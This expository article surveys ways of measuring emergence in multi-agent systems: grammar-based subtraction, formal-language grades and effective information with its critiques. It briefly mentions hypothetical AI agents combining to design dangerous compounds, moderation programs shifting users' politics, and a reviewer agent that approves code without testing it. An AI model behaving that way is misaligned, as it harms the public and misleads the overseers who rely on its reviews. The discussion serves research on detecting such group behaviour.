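# Measuring emergent capabilities in multi-agent systems by comparing the group with its parts

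## What it means for a group to do something its members do not

A system of interacting parts shows emergence when it has properties or behaviour that the parts do not have on their own. In a multi-agent system the parts are agents, which take in information about their surroundings and act on it, such as insects, robots, trading programs, or programs that run on language models. Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has produced several ways to quantify emergence. Most involve comparing a description of each agent with a description of the whole system, and measuring what in the second cannot be predicted from the agents taken separately.

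Termites are the standard example. Colonies of some species hold millions of insects and build mounds several metres tall, and *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* cites reports of mounds over 8 metres. Each worker picks up a pellet of soil, carries it and drops it. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (Facchini, Rathery and colleagues, 2024) notes that biologists doubt a single termite's memory and sense of its own body can explain the nest. Instead, the half-built nest guides the work, because the shape or smell of a spot changes the chance that a passing termite drops its pellet there. The biologist Grassé named this stigmergy.

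Facchini and colleagues filmed small groups of termites on disks of damp clay. The insects took pellets from all over the disk but dropped them mainly at the tips of two clay pillars and along the disk's rim, where water evaporated fastest. In a simulation with a single rule, which made building depend only on how sharply the surface curved and included no description of a mound, building started at the same pillar tips.

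### Describing the colony twice

A *micro-level description* records the state or behaviour of every agent. For the colony, it would list each termite's position and whether it is carrying a pellet. A *macro-level description* summarises the whole group, such as the height of the mound, the average heading of a flock, or the result of a vote. A *coarse-graining* is a rule that merges many micro-level states into one macro-level state. If five agents each vote yes or no, there are 32 possible micro-level states, and the coarse-graining "number of yes votes" merges them into six macro-level states.

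The micro-level state must determine the macro-level state, a relation philosophers call supervenience. If two termite colonies are identical in every micro-level detail, their mounds must be the same height. It is easy to accidentally leave something out of the micro-level description that this relation requires. For example, the termites' current positions do not determine the mound's height, because the height depends on pellets that other workers laid months ago. The description must include the pellets too. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* that the environment can be modeled as another agent, which solves this problem.

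Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, turn the requirement into a statistical condition. If X is the micro-level state now, V the macro-level state now, and X′ the micro-level state at some later time, then an observer who already knows X must learn nothing further about X′ from V. An exact summary such as an average meets the condition, and so does an average with measurement noise added. When the researchers studied macaques reaching with one arm, they could not use the wrist position measured by motion capture as V, because it is not a function of the cortical activity recorded on 64 electrode channels. They used the wrist position that a regression model computed from the electrode signals alone. Otherwise, information that the electrodes did not record could have been mistaken for a property of the whole.

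### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines a kind of emergence that is possible even if the micro-level state fixes everything about the whole. He calls a macro-level state *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the outside conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but only by simulation.

Bedau's main illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. The future of some patterns is easy to work out. The "glider", a group of five living cells, returns to its own shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, and will do so for ever on an otherwise empty grid. The "R pentomino" also has five cells, but it spreads into a disordered mix of debris and gliders.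 As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run the rule and watch. Even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to work through the same steps, though it would finish sooner.

Critics have replied that Bedau's definition makes emergence a fact about what people can work out, not about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes the objection to Wilson (2013). But Bedau meant the definition to depend on whether a shortcut exists, regardless of whether anyone has found it. The dispute matters little for measuring group behaviour, because on either reading somebody has to run or observe the group to learn what it does.

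Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau found the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and complained that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, which were by then about twenty-five years old.

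The comparison methods have no bearing on the dispute over strong emergence. A researcher who uses one computes the macro-level state from the micro-level record, and so has already made the deduction that strong emergence rules out. If the agents are software, anyone who has the code, the inputs and the random draws can also run the group again and get the same result. Rosas and colleagues say their own theory concerns predictive power and is unrelated to strong emergence in Chalmers's sense.

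In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, Bar-Yam (2004) uses "strong" differently, applying it to any constraint on a whole system that no observation of its subsystems would reveal. His example is a string of bits that must always contain an odd number of ones. The bits in any smaller subset appear free to take any value, so the constraint is visible only in the complete string. Several of the methods detect constraints of this kind. But these constraints are not strongly emergent in the sense relevant to Chalmers's argument, since anyone with the full string can check them by counting.

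### Behaviours, capabilities, goals and scale

An *emergent behaviour* is a behaviour of the whole that an observer who studies the parts separately does not see or cannot predict. The second condition matters more. Chalmers observes that if a property only had to belong to the whole and to none of its parts, file cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties.

An *emergent capability* is a task that the group can do, that no member can do alone, and that pooling the members' separate efforts does not explain. Suppose one agent, working alone, can answer questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question test, and another can answer questions 5 to 9. Together they cover nine questions, so pooling explains a group score of nine. If they answer question 10 after discussing it, and neither can answer it alone however often it tries, pooling does not explain the result. *Multi-Agent Risks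 from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, describes a possible case. A system that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals might together be able to design dangerous new compounds, which none of the three could come close to doing alone.

Hammond and colleagues treat emergent goals separately from emergent capabilities. They ascribe a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict what it does. For example, we can predict a termite colony's behaviour rather well by supposing that it aims to build a mound, though it would be odd to say that a single termite has this aim. They also imagine moderation programs on a social network that end up shifting users' political views, although the programs' designers only wanted them to raise engagement or filter out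 unwanted posts. A group could have an alarming goal but very little ability to pursue it.

The word "emergent" has another meaning in machine learning. Wei and colleagues (2022), whom Hammond and colleagues quote, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their definition compares single models of different sizes. Methods that compare a group with its parts examine the group's behaviour and capability. They do not determine the group's goals or concern model size.

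### Uncertainty in bits

Many of the measures rest on two quantities from information theory, and coins are enough to explain both. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. If its possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since a bet on heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

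*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. Say one agent chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin, and a second agent copies the choice nine times in ten. Before seeing the first agent's choice, an observer is 1 bit uncertain about the second agent's. After seeing it, the observer is 0.47 bits uncertain. The mutual information between the two choices is the difference, 0.53 bits. None of this requires a message to pass between them. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, recommend reading mutual information as the strength of the evidence that two parts of a system are coupled, whatever the coupling consists of.

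Now suppose two agents each flip a fair coin independently, and let Y record whether the coins differ. If you see only one coin, the chance that they differ is still one half, so the mutual information between either coin and Y is zero. The two coins together determine Y, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about it. This relation is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and it is about the smallest system in which the whole is informative but no part is informative on its own.

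The two-coin example also shows that a measure in bits can be high without weak emergence. We can work out whether two coins differ without a simulation, and Chalmers cites XOR as a case where the behaviour of the whole is an obvious consequence of the parts. By Bedau's test there is no emergence here, yet the comparison yields as many bits as Y can hold. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their own theory does not fit the conventional definitions of weak emergence. A high value is evidence that information sits in the combination of the agents, but not that anyone would find the result surprising or hard to derive.

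### The comparison that the methods share

The measures differ a good deal in their mathematics, but each involves the same four steps:

1. Choose the parts.
2. Choose the whole: a macro-level variable, or the joint behaviour of all the agents.
3. Work out what the parts alone would lead one to expect.
4. Measure the difference between that expectation and what the whole does.

Altmann and colleagues give a version with no information theory in it. Let F be a yes-or-no test of behaviour, π₁ to π_N the policies of the separate agents (the rules by which each picks its actions), and π the policy of the group acting together. There is emergence when

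F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict one gets by requiring every agent to pass on its own. One of their test environments has two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and two agents that must each get through to a target on the far side. Each agent works out its route as if the other were not there. Both routes may be perfectly good, and the two agents may still meet in the gap. Here the difference is a simple yes or no, and the emergent behaviour is a failure.

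The choice of parts can change the answer completely. Mediano and colleagues show this by describing the two coins with the variables "whether the coins differ" and "first coin" instead of "first coin" and "second coin". The new pair holds the same information, but now a single part predicts Y perfectly, so the combination adds nothing. They consider this correct, because a theory about how wholes relate to parts should give a different answer for different parts. That seems fair, but it means a reported value is only as meaningful as the division behind it. The insects are a natural choice of parts in a termite colony, but the choice is less clear for a team of language-model programs, where one could count each program as a part, or each program together with its tools and notes.

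"What the parts alone would lead one to expect" is also ambiguous. Bar-Yam warns that it matters whether one observes a part in isolation or in its place within the system. For example, one can study a termite alone in a dish, or track one termite inside a working colony while ignoring the rest. The tracked termite has been responding to its nestmates, so some of what the interaction produced already counts as its own behaviour. Altmann and colleagues derive each agent's policy in isolation, whereas the measures that use mutual information usually start from records of agents in place. The two approaches can disagree about the same group without either being wrong.

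Hammond and colleagues contrast such comparisons with naming a behaviour in advance and trying to measure its presence or its cause. For example, a researcher can test whether simulated birds flock by tracking how closely their headings agree. This method is simple but finds only behaviour that someone thought to look for, whereas comparing levels could in principle detect behaviour that nobody had named. The difference is smaller in practice, because the test Rosas and colleagues use to detect emergence without naming a macro-level variable is practical only in small systems. For larger ones, they have to start with a candidate variable, such as the centre of a flock.

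In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that both approaches are "computationally expensive" and that their practical usefulness is "yet to be convincingly demonstrated". They give no figures for either claim. The computational expense depends on how fast the computing and data required grow as agents join the group, and the methods also depend on whether outsiders can get the data at all. Usefulness is harder to define. At the least, a measure should be high for systems whose group behaviour is well known, such as simulated flocks, and no higher than chance for shuffled data that no longer contains that behaviour. A stricter test is whether researchers can use the measure to find something in a group of language-model agents that a person reading their messages would have missed.

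## Listing the behaviours of the whole and removing those of the parts

The most direct way to compare a group with its members is to make two lists. One contains every state that the group reaches when its members interact, and the other contains every state that could result from combining the members' separate behaviours. Any state that appears only on the group's list counts as emergent. Kubík (2003), in *Towards a Formalization of Emergence*, formalized this method by treating agents as grammars. The method requires the agents' rules and a starting state, but no probabilities or advance description of the behaviour being sought.

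### Agents as rewriting rules

In computer science, a grammar consists of a starting symbol and a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A rule x → y allows one to replace x with y. For example, the rules S → aS and S → a turn the starting symbol S into a, aa, aaa and so on. The *language* of a grammar is the set of finished strings it can produce, and each of these strings is a *word*.

In Kubík's method, each agent is represented by a grammar, and all the grammars rewrite the same tape, which can be a two-dimensional grid. The symbols on the tape give the state of every agent and its surroundings, so a word is a complete micro-level description of the system at one moment. The method uses no coarse-graining, because the "whole" is the joint behaviour of all the agents, not a summary of it.

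The comparison has four steps:

1. Run all the agents together from the starting state, and write down every different word that appears on the tape. Call this set L_whole.
2. Run each agent from the same start with the other agents removed, and write down its words.
3. Lay the separate agents' words over one another in every possible combination. Call the resulting set L_sum.
4. Remove from L_whole every word that is also in L_sum.

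The set that remains is

L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum.

This can be tried with two agents, each with its own cell on a two-cell tape. Both cells start with *a*. Each agent writes *b* if the other has just written *a*, and writes *a* otherwise. An agent on its own writes *a* at every step because there is no other agent to react to. Superimposing the two solo runs therefore gives only the word *aa*.

When the agents run together, each sees that the other has written a, so both write b. Then each sees a b, so both go back to a. The pair alternates between aa and bb forever, so L_whole = {aa, bb}. Removing aa leaves bb.

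This result is correct, since neither agent ever writes b on its own, but it is unsurprising. The rule itself mentions b, and anyone can work out the alternation in their head. Bedau's test requires that the behaviour can be found only by simulation, so bb is not even weakly emergent.

### Adding up separate behaviours

The two agents above never write in the same place. When agents do, step 3 needs a rule for which symbol to keep. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) restates Kubík's rule, which combines two words cell by cell. An agent's symbol replaces a symbol for the surroundings, and any symbol replaces a blank. If both words have an agent in the same cell, the agent's symbol from the first word is kept, so one has to repeat the operation with the words in every order.

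Their example has three agents, whose separate words are

- f a₁ o f
- o a₂ f f
- f o f f a₃

where f marks a free cell and o an occupied one. Agents 1 and 2 both claim the second cell. The six possible orders produce four different words: f a₁ o f a₃, f a₁ f f a₃, o a₂ f f a₃ and f a₂ f f a₃. Every one of them contains agent 3 and either agent 1 or agent 2, but never all three. If the agents were robots, which do not vanish when another robot turns up, the real system could never be in any of these states.

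Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, acknowledge that superimposing separate behaviours often yields illegal states. These states do not affect the result of the subtraction, because removing a word that is not in L_whole changes nothing. However, generating them wastes computing time, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

It matters more what one means by running an agent "alone". In the example above, I̶t̶ the missing partner left an empty cell behind.

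Suppose a researcher instead records what each agent writes while the pair is working together. Each agent writes both a and b, so L_sum contains aa, ab, ba and bb. The subtraction now leaves no emergent behaviour, even though the agents and their rule have not changed. This example illustrates Bar-Yam's warning about parts in isolation and parts in place.

The result also depends on the starting state. If the tape begins as ab, the first agent sees a b and writes a, while the second sees an a and writes b, so the tape stays at ab forever. On its own, the second agent would have begun with b and then switched to a, so L_sum is {ab, aa}. Because that set includes ab, the method finds no emergent behaviour, even though the second agent keeps writing b only because its partner is there.

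### Trivial interactions included, important ones missed

Kubík illustrated his method with a small Game of Life in which each cell is an agent. A living cell with no living neighbours dies, and a dead cell with none stays dead. If running a cell alone means that all the others are dead, no solo run brings a cell to life. Subtracting the solo runs therefore leaves every state in which a cell that started dead is alive.

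Those states include each step of the glider, as most people would hope. They also include the disordered debris of the R pentomino and the "blinker", a row of three living cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. The method treats all three alike because it counts any interaction that produces a new state, whether or not anyone would care about that state.

A square block of four living cells, however, does not count as emergent. Each cell survives because it has three living neighbours, and no dead cell nearby has enough living neighbours to come alive. The block therefore lasts for ever, although each of its cells would die at the next step without the others. But L_whole contains only one word, the starting state, and L_sum also contains that word, so subtracting L_sum from L_whole leaves nothing.

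Veloz (2021), in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes*, makes a similar objection using cells. A living cell produces itself using only actions its components can perform, provided the right metabolic pathways are active. Self-production therefore falls within the superimposed behaviour of the parts, so Kubík's definition does not count it as emergent.

The underlying problem is that the subtraction finds states that interaction adds but not states that it prevents. In Bar-Yam's example, a string of bits must contain an odd number of ones. If each bit can be 0 or 1 on its own, L_sum contains every possible string, including all the permitted ones, so L_ξ is empty. One could look for the constraint in L_sum − L_whole, the states that the parts allow but the whole never reaches. But that set would also contain all the illegal states that superimposing creates.

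A set of words also leaves out how often each state occurs. Traders who ignore one another might all sell at once every few decades by coincidence, while traders who watch one another might do so every year, but both markets would have the same list of states.

The method handles mere aggregates well. Luong (2014), in *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems*, objects that defining emergence as any unexpected property that the whole has and its components lack would include properties that can be calculated by summing over the components. Chalmers's deck of cards has a thickness that no single card has. But each card lies where it would lie anyway, so superimposing the cards gives the whole deck and the method counts no behaviour as emergent.

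### Deciding which states matter

Kubík's formalism did not explicitly provide for different types of agent, and it was unclear how to apply it to agents that move. *Formalization of emergence in multi-agent systems* (Teo, Luong and Szabo, 2013) extended it to both, and to open systems, which agents can enter and leave. In Szabo and Teo's version, an agent consists of a set of attributes, a set of behaviour rules and a starting state. For an agent that moves, the attributes include its position and velocity. A model can therefore include ducks that fly at most two cells per step and geese that fly at most three. The simulation runs until the system returns to a state it has already been in.

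These extensions also measure the extent of emergence by the number of words in L_ξ, which Szabo and Teo also report as a share of L_whole. For the two agents that write a and b, the share is one half. The measure counts the group's states that the parts cannot account for, but it does not show whether those states are important.

Szabo and Teo narrow both sets to keep them manageable. They limit L_whole to the states that result from interactions the modeller wants to study. They would limit L_sum to feasible combinations, but leave the method for finding these to future work. For instance, if one car is behind another on a one-way street, their order cannot reverse in the next step.

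Only the restriction to interesting interactions helps with trivial results, since removing impossible combinations from L_sum cannot shorten the list of emergent states. The restriction is a reasonable reply to the objection that any interaction counts, but it requires someone to decide in advance which interactions are of interest. An unexpected behaviour may well come from an interaction that nobody thought worth including.

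Szabo and Teo also interpret the result more cautiously than Kubík, who called everything in L_ξ emergence. They call its members "emergent property states", from which an expert still has to pick out a property such as flocking. They define a flock as at least five birds of the same type flying together, each with an immediate neighbour of its type. In a simulation with ten birds, 23 of the 26 states remained after the subtraction, so distinguishing interesting behaviour from the rest depended mostly on this definition.

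They then propose a way to avoid calculating L_sum. For each state of the system, they measure how far each agent is from its starting state, subtract the distance it would have reached alone, and average over the agents. They add a similar term for changes in the environment. If this *degree of interaction* exceeds a chosen threshold, the state counts as emergent. With a coded as 0 and b as 1, the word bb scores 1 and aa scores 0, so the example gives the same answer as before.

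The two procedures can disagree because the new score compares distances rather than states. A bird that would have flown three cells east alone, but flies three cells north with other birds, ends up equally far from its start. On a square grid, its change of position therefore adds nothing to the score. Szabo and Teo acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of attributes and that the score covers only direct interaction. The score is therefore poorly suited to termites, which influence one another through the pellets they leave behind.

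Szabo and colleagues tried other substitutes, such as counting how many agents were applying a rule that involves their neighbours. They also compared a graph of which agents interact with the graph of a flock seen earlier. This comparison works only if an example of the behaviour is already available. They did not measure how many of the states they picked out were emergent, or how many emergent states they missed.

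Another reply is to set stricter requirements for the pattern. Denzler (2023), in *Approaching Emergent Patterns with Kronecker Algebra in Industrial Agents*, builds on Kubík's work but requires interacting agents to create, without external control, a robust pattern that is new relative to the parts. The alternation between aa and bb would probably fail on robustness, because if a single fault changes aa to ab, the tape stays at ab and the alternation ends permanently.

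Denzler does not require the pattern to be surprising, because surprise is subjective and fades as the observer learns about the system. He represents agents as state machines and combines them with matrix operations. In a model of a messaging system where some programs publish messages and others subscribe to them, he found patterns that no single agent could execute. He notes the lack of multiple experiments as a limitation.

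The method can miss even a behaviour that everyone agrees is important if the words leave out a detail needed to identify it. Luong applies the grammar-based approach to deadlock, in which two threads of a computer program each hold a resource that the other needs, and both wait forever. A thread running alone never has to wait, so if the words record that a thread is waiting, the deadlocked state is absent from L_sum. But if they record only which resources each thread holds, a deadlock can look the same as two solo runs that are both halfway through, and the subtraction removes it.

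### A stricter account of what the parts add up to

Freund, Kelemen and Păun (2003), in *A Note on Emergence in Multi-Agent String Processing Systems*, also treat agents as grammars. They consider every language that can be built from the languages of the parts with a set of standard operations, rather than by superimposing words. There is emergence if the language of the whole is not among these.

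The operations come from the theory of formal languages. They include:

- merging two languages into one;
- joining words end to end, or repeating them;
- replacing each symbol with a fixed string, or undoing such a replacement;
- keeping only the words that fit a pattern which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check.

Freund and colleagues define several grades of emergence, based on how many of the operations they allow. Allowing more operations lets the parts account for more of the whole's behaviours, which makes it harder for the whole to count as emergent.

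Their example uses two very simple grammars. One has the single rule A → aB. The other has the rules B → Ab and B → b. On its own, the first can produce only aB, and the second only Ab and b. Now let them take turns on a shared string that starts as A. One possible sequence is

A → aB → aAb → aaBb → aabb.

Together, the two grammars can produce any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. This language is infinite, while the parts' languages contain three short words in total. The operations can turn finite languages only into *regular* ones, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Checking that the numbers of a's and b's match requires counting without limit, so the operations cannot produce the pair's language from those of its parts.

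Interaction alone is not enough to produce this kind of emergence. Freund and colleagues point out that in a cooperating distributed grammar system, another common arrangement, grammars with regular rules still produce only regular languages, however they take turns. In the example, by contrast, each grammar can rewrite a symbol that the other treats as finished.

They also propose a numerical scale. Formal language theory ranks languages by complexity, from regular through linear, context-free and context-sensitive to recursively enumerable, the class of all languages whose strings a computer program can list. A system is *t-emergent* if the language of the whole is t levels above those of the parts. The language of matching a's and b's is linear and those of its parts are regular, so that pair of grammars is 1-emergent.

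The earlier pair, which alternates between aa and bb, is not emergent by this standard, because its language has two words and every finite language is regular. This answers the objection about trivial interactions, but the standard also rules out nearly every other system. A fixed number of birds on a bounded grid can be in only finitely many states, and so can a bounded Game of Life, so neither could show emergence, no matter how striking its patterns are.

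The definition also works poorly when a part is very capable. Suppose one agent's language consists of every string of a's and b's followed by its mirror image. If the allowed operations also include intersection, which keeps only the words two languages share, this language alone is enough to build every recursively enumerable language. No group containing that agent could then show emergence at the strictest grade. The definition fits only a small class of systems, those with simple parts and unlimited output.

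### Writing a grammar for a language-model agent

To apply Kubík's method to a team of two language-model agents, one that writes code and one that reviews it, a researcher would first have to choose the symbols. The obvious choice is the tokens, or fragments of text, that the models produce, with the shared transcript as the tape. The models then supply the rewriting rules, since each assigns a probability to every possible next token.

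This method is hard to apply to language models because they usually pick tokens at random and give almost every token at least a tiny probability. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely tokens, either agent alone could in principle write any text that the pair writes. L_sum would then contain practically every text, and subtracting it would leave practically nothing. Researchers could make the models always choose the most likely token, but they would then be studying agents that behave differently from the ones in use. They could instead count only texts above some minimum probability, but the result would depend on the minimum they chose.

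It would be easier to handle a smaller set of symbols, such as "submit code", "request changes", "revise", "approve" and "wait". The agents would then resemble Denzler's state machines. But suppose that after a long, friendly exchange, the reviewer starts approving code without testing it. The method could detect this only if the researcher had thought of the behaviour beforehand and given it a separate symbol, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

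Szabo and Teo's version also requires the behaviour rules to stay the same throughout and, for the degree of interaction, every attribute to be a number. They suggest converting other attributes, such as colours, into numbers, but leave the details to the modeller. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its behaviour depends on its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has saved, so the state would have to include all of these. Since the transcript grows with every message, the system would not return to an earlier state, and the researcher would have to decide when to stop the simulation.

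Finally, the researcher would need a sensible way to run each agent alone. A reviewer with nothing to review does very little, so even its ordinary comments in the group would count as emergent. Giving it a fixed piece of code to review would be fairer, but if the other agent wrote that code, the baseline would already include some of the interaction. If both agents edit the same file, superimposing their separate drafts symbol by symbol would produce a program that neither agent would write and that probably would not run.

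## Testing whether a coarser description has stronger causal links

A list of states leaves out how likely one state is to follow another. A *transition matrix* records this. It has a row for each state the system can be in now and a column for each state it could be in next, and each entry is the probability of that move. Here is the matrix for the two agents that each write b if the other has just written a, and write a otherwise:

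| Now | Next: aa | Next: ab | Next: ba | Next: bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed using such matrices to compare levels of description. They score the micro-level matrix by how strongly the present state determines the next, then merge some of the states and score the resulting smaller matrix in the same way. If the smaller matrix scores higher, the system shows *causal emergence*.

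Kubík compared a group with its members running alone. This theory instead tests whether a summary of the group, such as "the colony has chosen the northern nest", captures cause and effect better than a list of what every ant is doing. The micro level is the joint state of all the agents, so it already includes their interactions, and the test therefore cannot determine whether agents do more together than apart. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* notes that earlier claims that the group-level description is better, including claims about ant colonies, mostly rested on qualitative arguments.

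### Effective information

The score, called *effective information* (EI), is the mutual information between the present state and the next one when an experimenter sets each present state with equal probability. The experimenter has to set the states because a system left to itself may never visit some of them. If the two agents start at aa, their log will contain only aa and bb, so it will not show what they would do from ab. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares the procedure to a randomised trial, where researchers assign the treatments instead of observing who happens to take them.

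The formula is

EI = H(average row) − average of H(row).

This is the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), where X is the present state and Y is the next state. The average row gives the chance of each next state when the experimenter picks the present state at random.

Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence* uses the example of a light switch with a faulty bulb. The bulb is on 80% of the time when the switch is up and always off when it is down. The probabilities of the bulb being on and off form two rows, (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1), with entropies of 0.72 and 0 bits, or 0.36 on average. The average of the two rows is (0.4, 0.6), which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The effective information (EI) is the difference, 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits. If the bulb always came on when the switch was up, the EI would be 1 bit.

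EI can be low for two reasons. The next state may be random, or many present states may lead to the same next state. Hoel measures the two separately. For a system with n states,

- determinism = 1 − (average of H(row)) / log₂ n
- degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ n
- EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

He calls the difference between determinism and degeneracy the *effectiveness*. It equals 1 only if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to.

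Merging states always lowers log₂ n, so EI can rise only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls. For the two agents above, each row has a single 1, and no two are in the same column, so effectiveness is already 1 and EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. Merging states therefore cannot raise EI, and the alternation between aa and bb, which is emergent by Kubík's subtraction, involves no causal emergence.

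### The eight-state chain

Hoel's simplest example of causal emergence has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. If the system starts in the eighth state, it stays there.

One can think of the eight states as the possible combinations of votes by three agents, each voting 0 or 1. If all three vote 1, they keep those votes forever. Otherwise, they keep changing their votes at random among the other seven combinations.

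The EI at the micro level is the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows. The experimenter picks one of the first seven states 7/8 of the time, and each of those leads to any given member of the seven with probability 1/7. Every next state therefore has a probability of 1/8, so the average row has an entropy of 3 bits. The first seven rows each have an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and the last has none, so the average is 2.46 bits. The EI is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

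We can now merge the first seven states into one macro-level state, "no consensus". Setting a macro-level state means setting each of the micro-level states inside it equally often. From any of the seven, the system always stays among the seven. In the new matrix, each of the two states always leads to itself, so EI is 1 bit. Merging has raised EI by 0.46 bits, which is the amount of causal emergence.

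The gap is larger in bigger systems of the same kind. If 999 states jump at random among themselves and one stays put, the micro level has an EI of 0.01 bits, while the merged version still has 1 bit.

A coarser description can have stronger causal links even when the system isn't random. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs were on a step earlier. Many of the network's states lead to the same next state, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its EI is 2.43 bits. The best coarse-graining removes the degeneracy and has an EI of 3 bits. The original method finds the best coarse-graining by trying all of them, which soon becomes impractical as systems grow. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes neural networks that learn a coarse-graining from data instead.

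### Where the extra information comes from

In the eight-state example, the two EI values come from different experiments. The experimenter sets the eighth state one time in eight at the micro level, but half the time at the macro level because there are only two states there.

Suppose the experimenter at the micro level also sets the eighth state half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven. The next state now has an entropy of 2.40 bits. Knowing the present state reduces this to 1.40 bits on average, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as at the macro level.

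We can also describe the original micro-level experiment at the macro level. The experimenter then sets "no consensus" seven times in eight, and the macro-level mutual information falls to 0.54 bits.

| How often the experimenter sets the eighth state | Micro level | Macro level |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the two experiments match, neither level has an advantage. The theory's gain comes from comparing the micro level in the first row with the macro level in the second.

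The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He uses a slightly different chain, in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. That chain loses information through degeneracy rather than randomness, but its EI is also 0.54 bits and also rises to 1 bit after merging. Aaronson calls the increase "a normalization issue". Anyone who knows the micro-level state can work out the macro-level state, but not the reverse. So if the same experiments are used at both levels, the micro-level state always predicts the future at least as well as the macro-level state. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

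### Hoel's reply

Hoel had already said that a macro-level description changes which interventions the experimenter makes. He thinks this is how causal emergence works, not a flaw in the theory, and explains it with Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

In that theory, a channel is a matrix that gives the probability of each output for each input. How much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The *channel capacity* is the most that can get through for any choice of these frequencies. A good code avoids inputs that the receiver is likely to confuse.

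Hoel treats a transition matrix as a channel from interventions to effects. In a four-state version of the chain, the system jumps at random among three states but stays in the fourth once there. If a sender uses each state as a separate symbol, only 0.81 of the 2 bits sent per step get through. If the sender treats the first three states as one symbol, each step carries 1 bit without error. A 12-bit message then takes 12 steps instead of 6, but arrives intact. On this view, a macro-level description is a code that makes good use of the system's capacity.

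The analogy is sound, but it does not show that the macro level can do anything the micro level cannot. The capacity of the eight-state chain is a property of its micro-level matrix, and it is 1 bit before any states are merged. Merging states helps to find the interventions that achieve this capacity. Hoel says that the highest EI over all macro-level descriptions, which he calls the *causal capacity*, can never exceed the channel capacity.

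The analogy also shows which systems cannot gain EI from merging states under the original theory. If all the rows contain the same probabilities in different orders, and all the columns have the same total, then setting every state equally often already achieves the channel capacity, which merging states cannot exceed.

In his primer, Hoel argues that matching experiments lead to absurd results. To measure the causal link between a light switch and a bulb, an experimenter would have to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down", and weight the two positions accordingly. Experimenters do not do this in practice. A medical trial gives half its patients the drug and half the placebo, regardless of how many molecular states correspond to each.

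This seems right as advice for measuring a single causal link. A researcher who wants to know whether a consensus among three agents will last should compare consensus with its absence, and has no reason to test the absence seven times as often. But the advice does not show that one level has more causal power than another, because that claim compares two numbers from different experiments. It is also unclear whether anything in the system's normal surroundings sets it to consensus half the time. Hoel says only that nature may sometimes do something similar.

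Hoel concedes in the primer that nobody has proved that EI is the one right measure, and that a better one might not show causal emergence. *Consilience in Causation* tested more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields. All of them showed causal emergence under many conditions, and EI was the most conservative. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on using EI, but it does not refute Aaronson's argument about prediction.

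### Explanations, mixtures and time

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that EI measures something useful but denies that it measures new causal powers. No one can intervene on a macro-level state without also intervening on the micro-level state beneath it. If three agents reach a consensus, each has cast a particular vote. Any extra causal power at the macro level should therefore show up at the micro level too, since the same intervention changes both.

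Dewhurst concludes that the theory supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, in which a coarser description gives people better explanations and predictions. He connects this with Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", a regularity that allows a more efficient description than a complete list of the details. Whether a description is more efficient is objective, so a pattern can be real even if it adds no new powers. This weaker claim is probably enough for anyone measuring group behaviour, because they can find out which summary of the group is worth tracking without settling the metaphysics.

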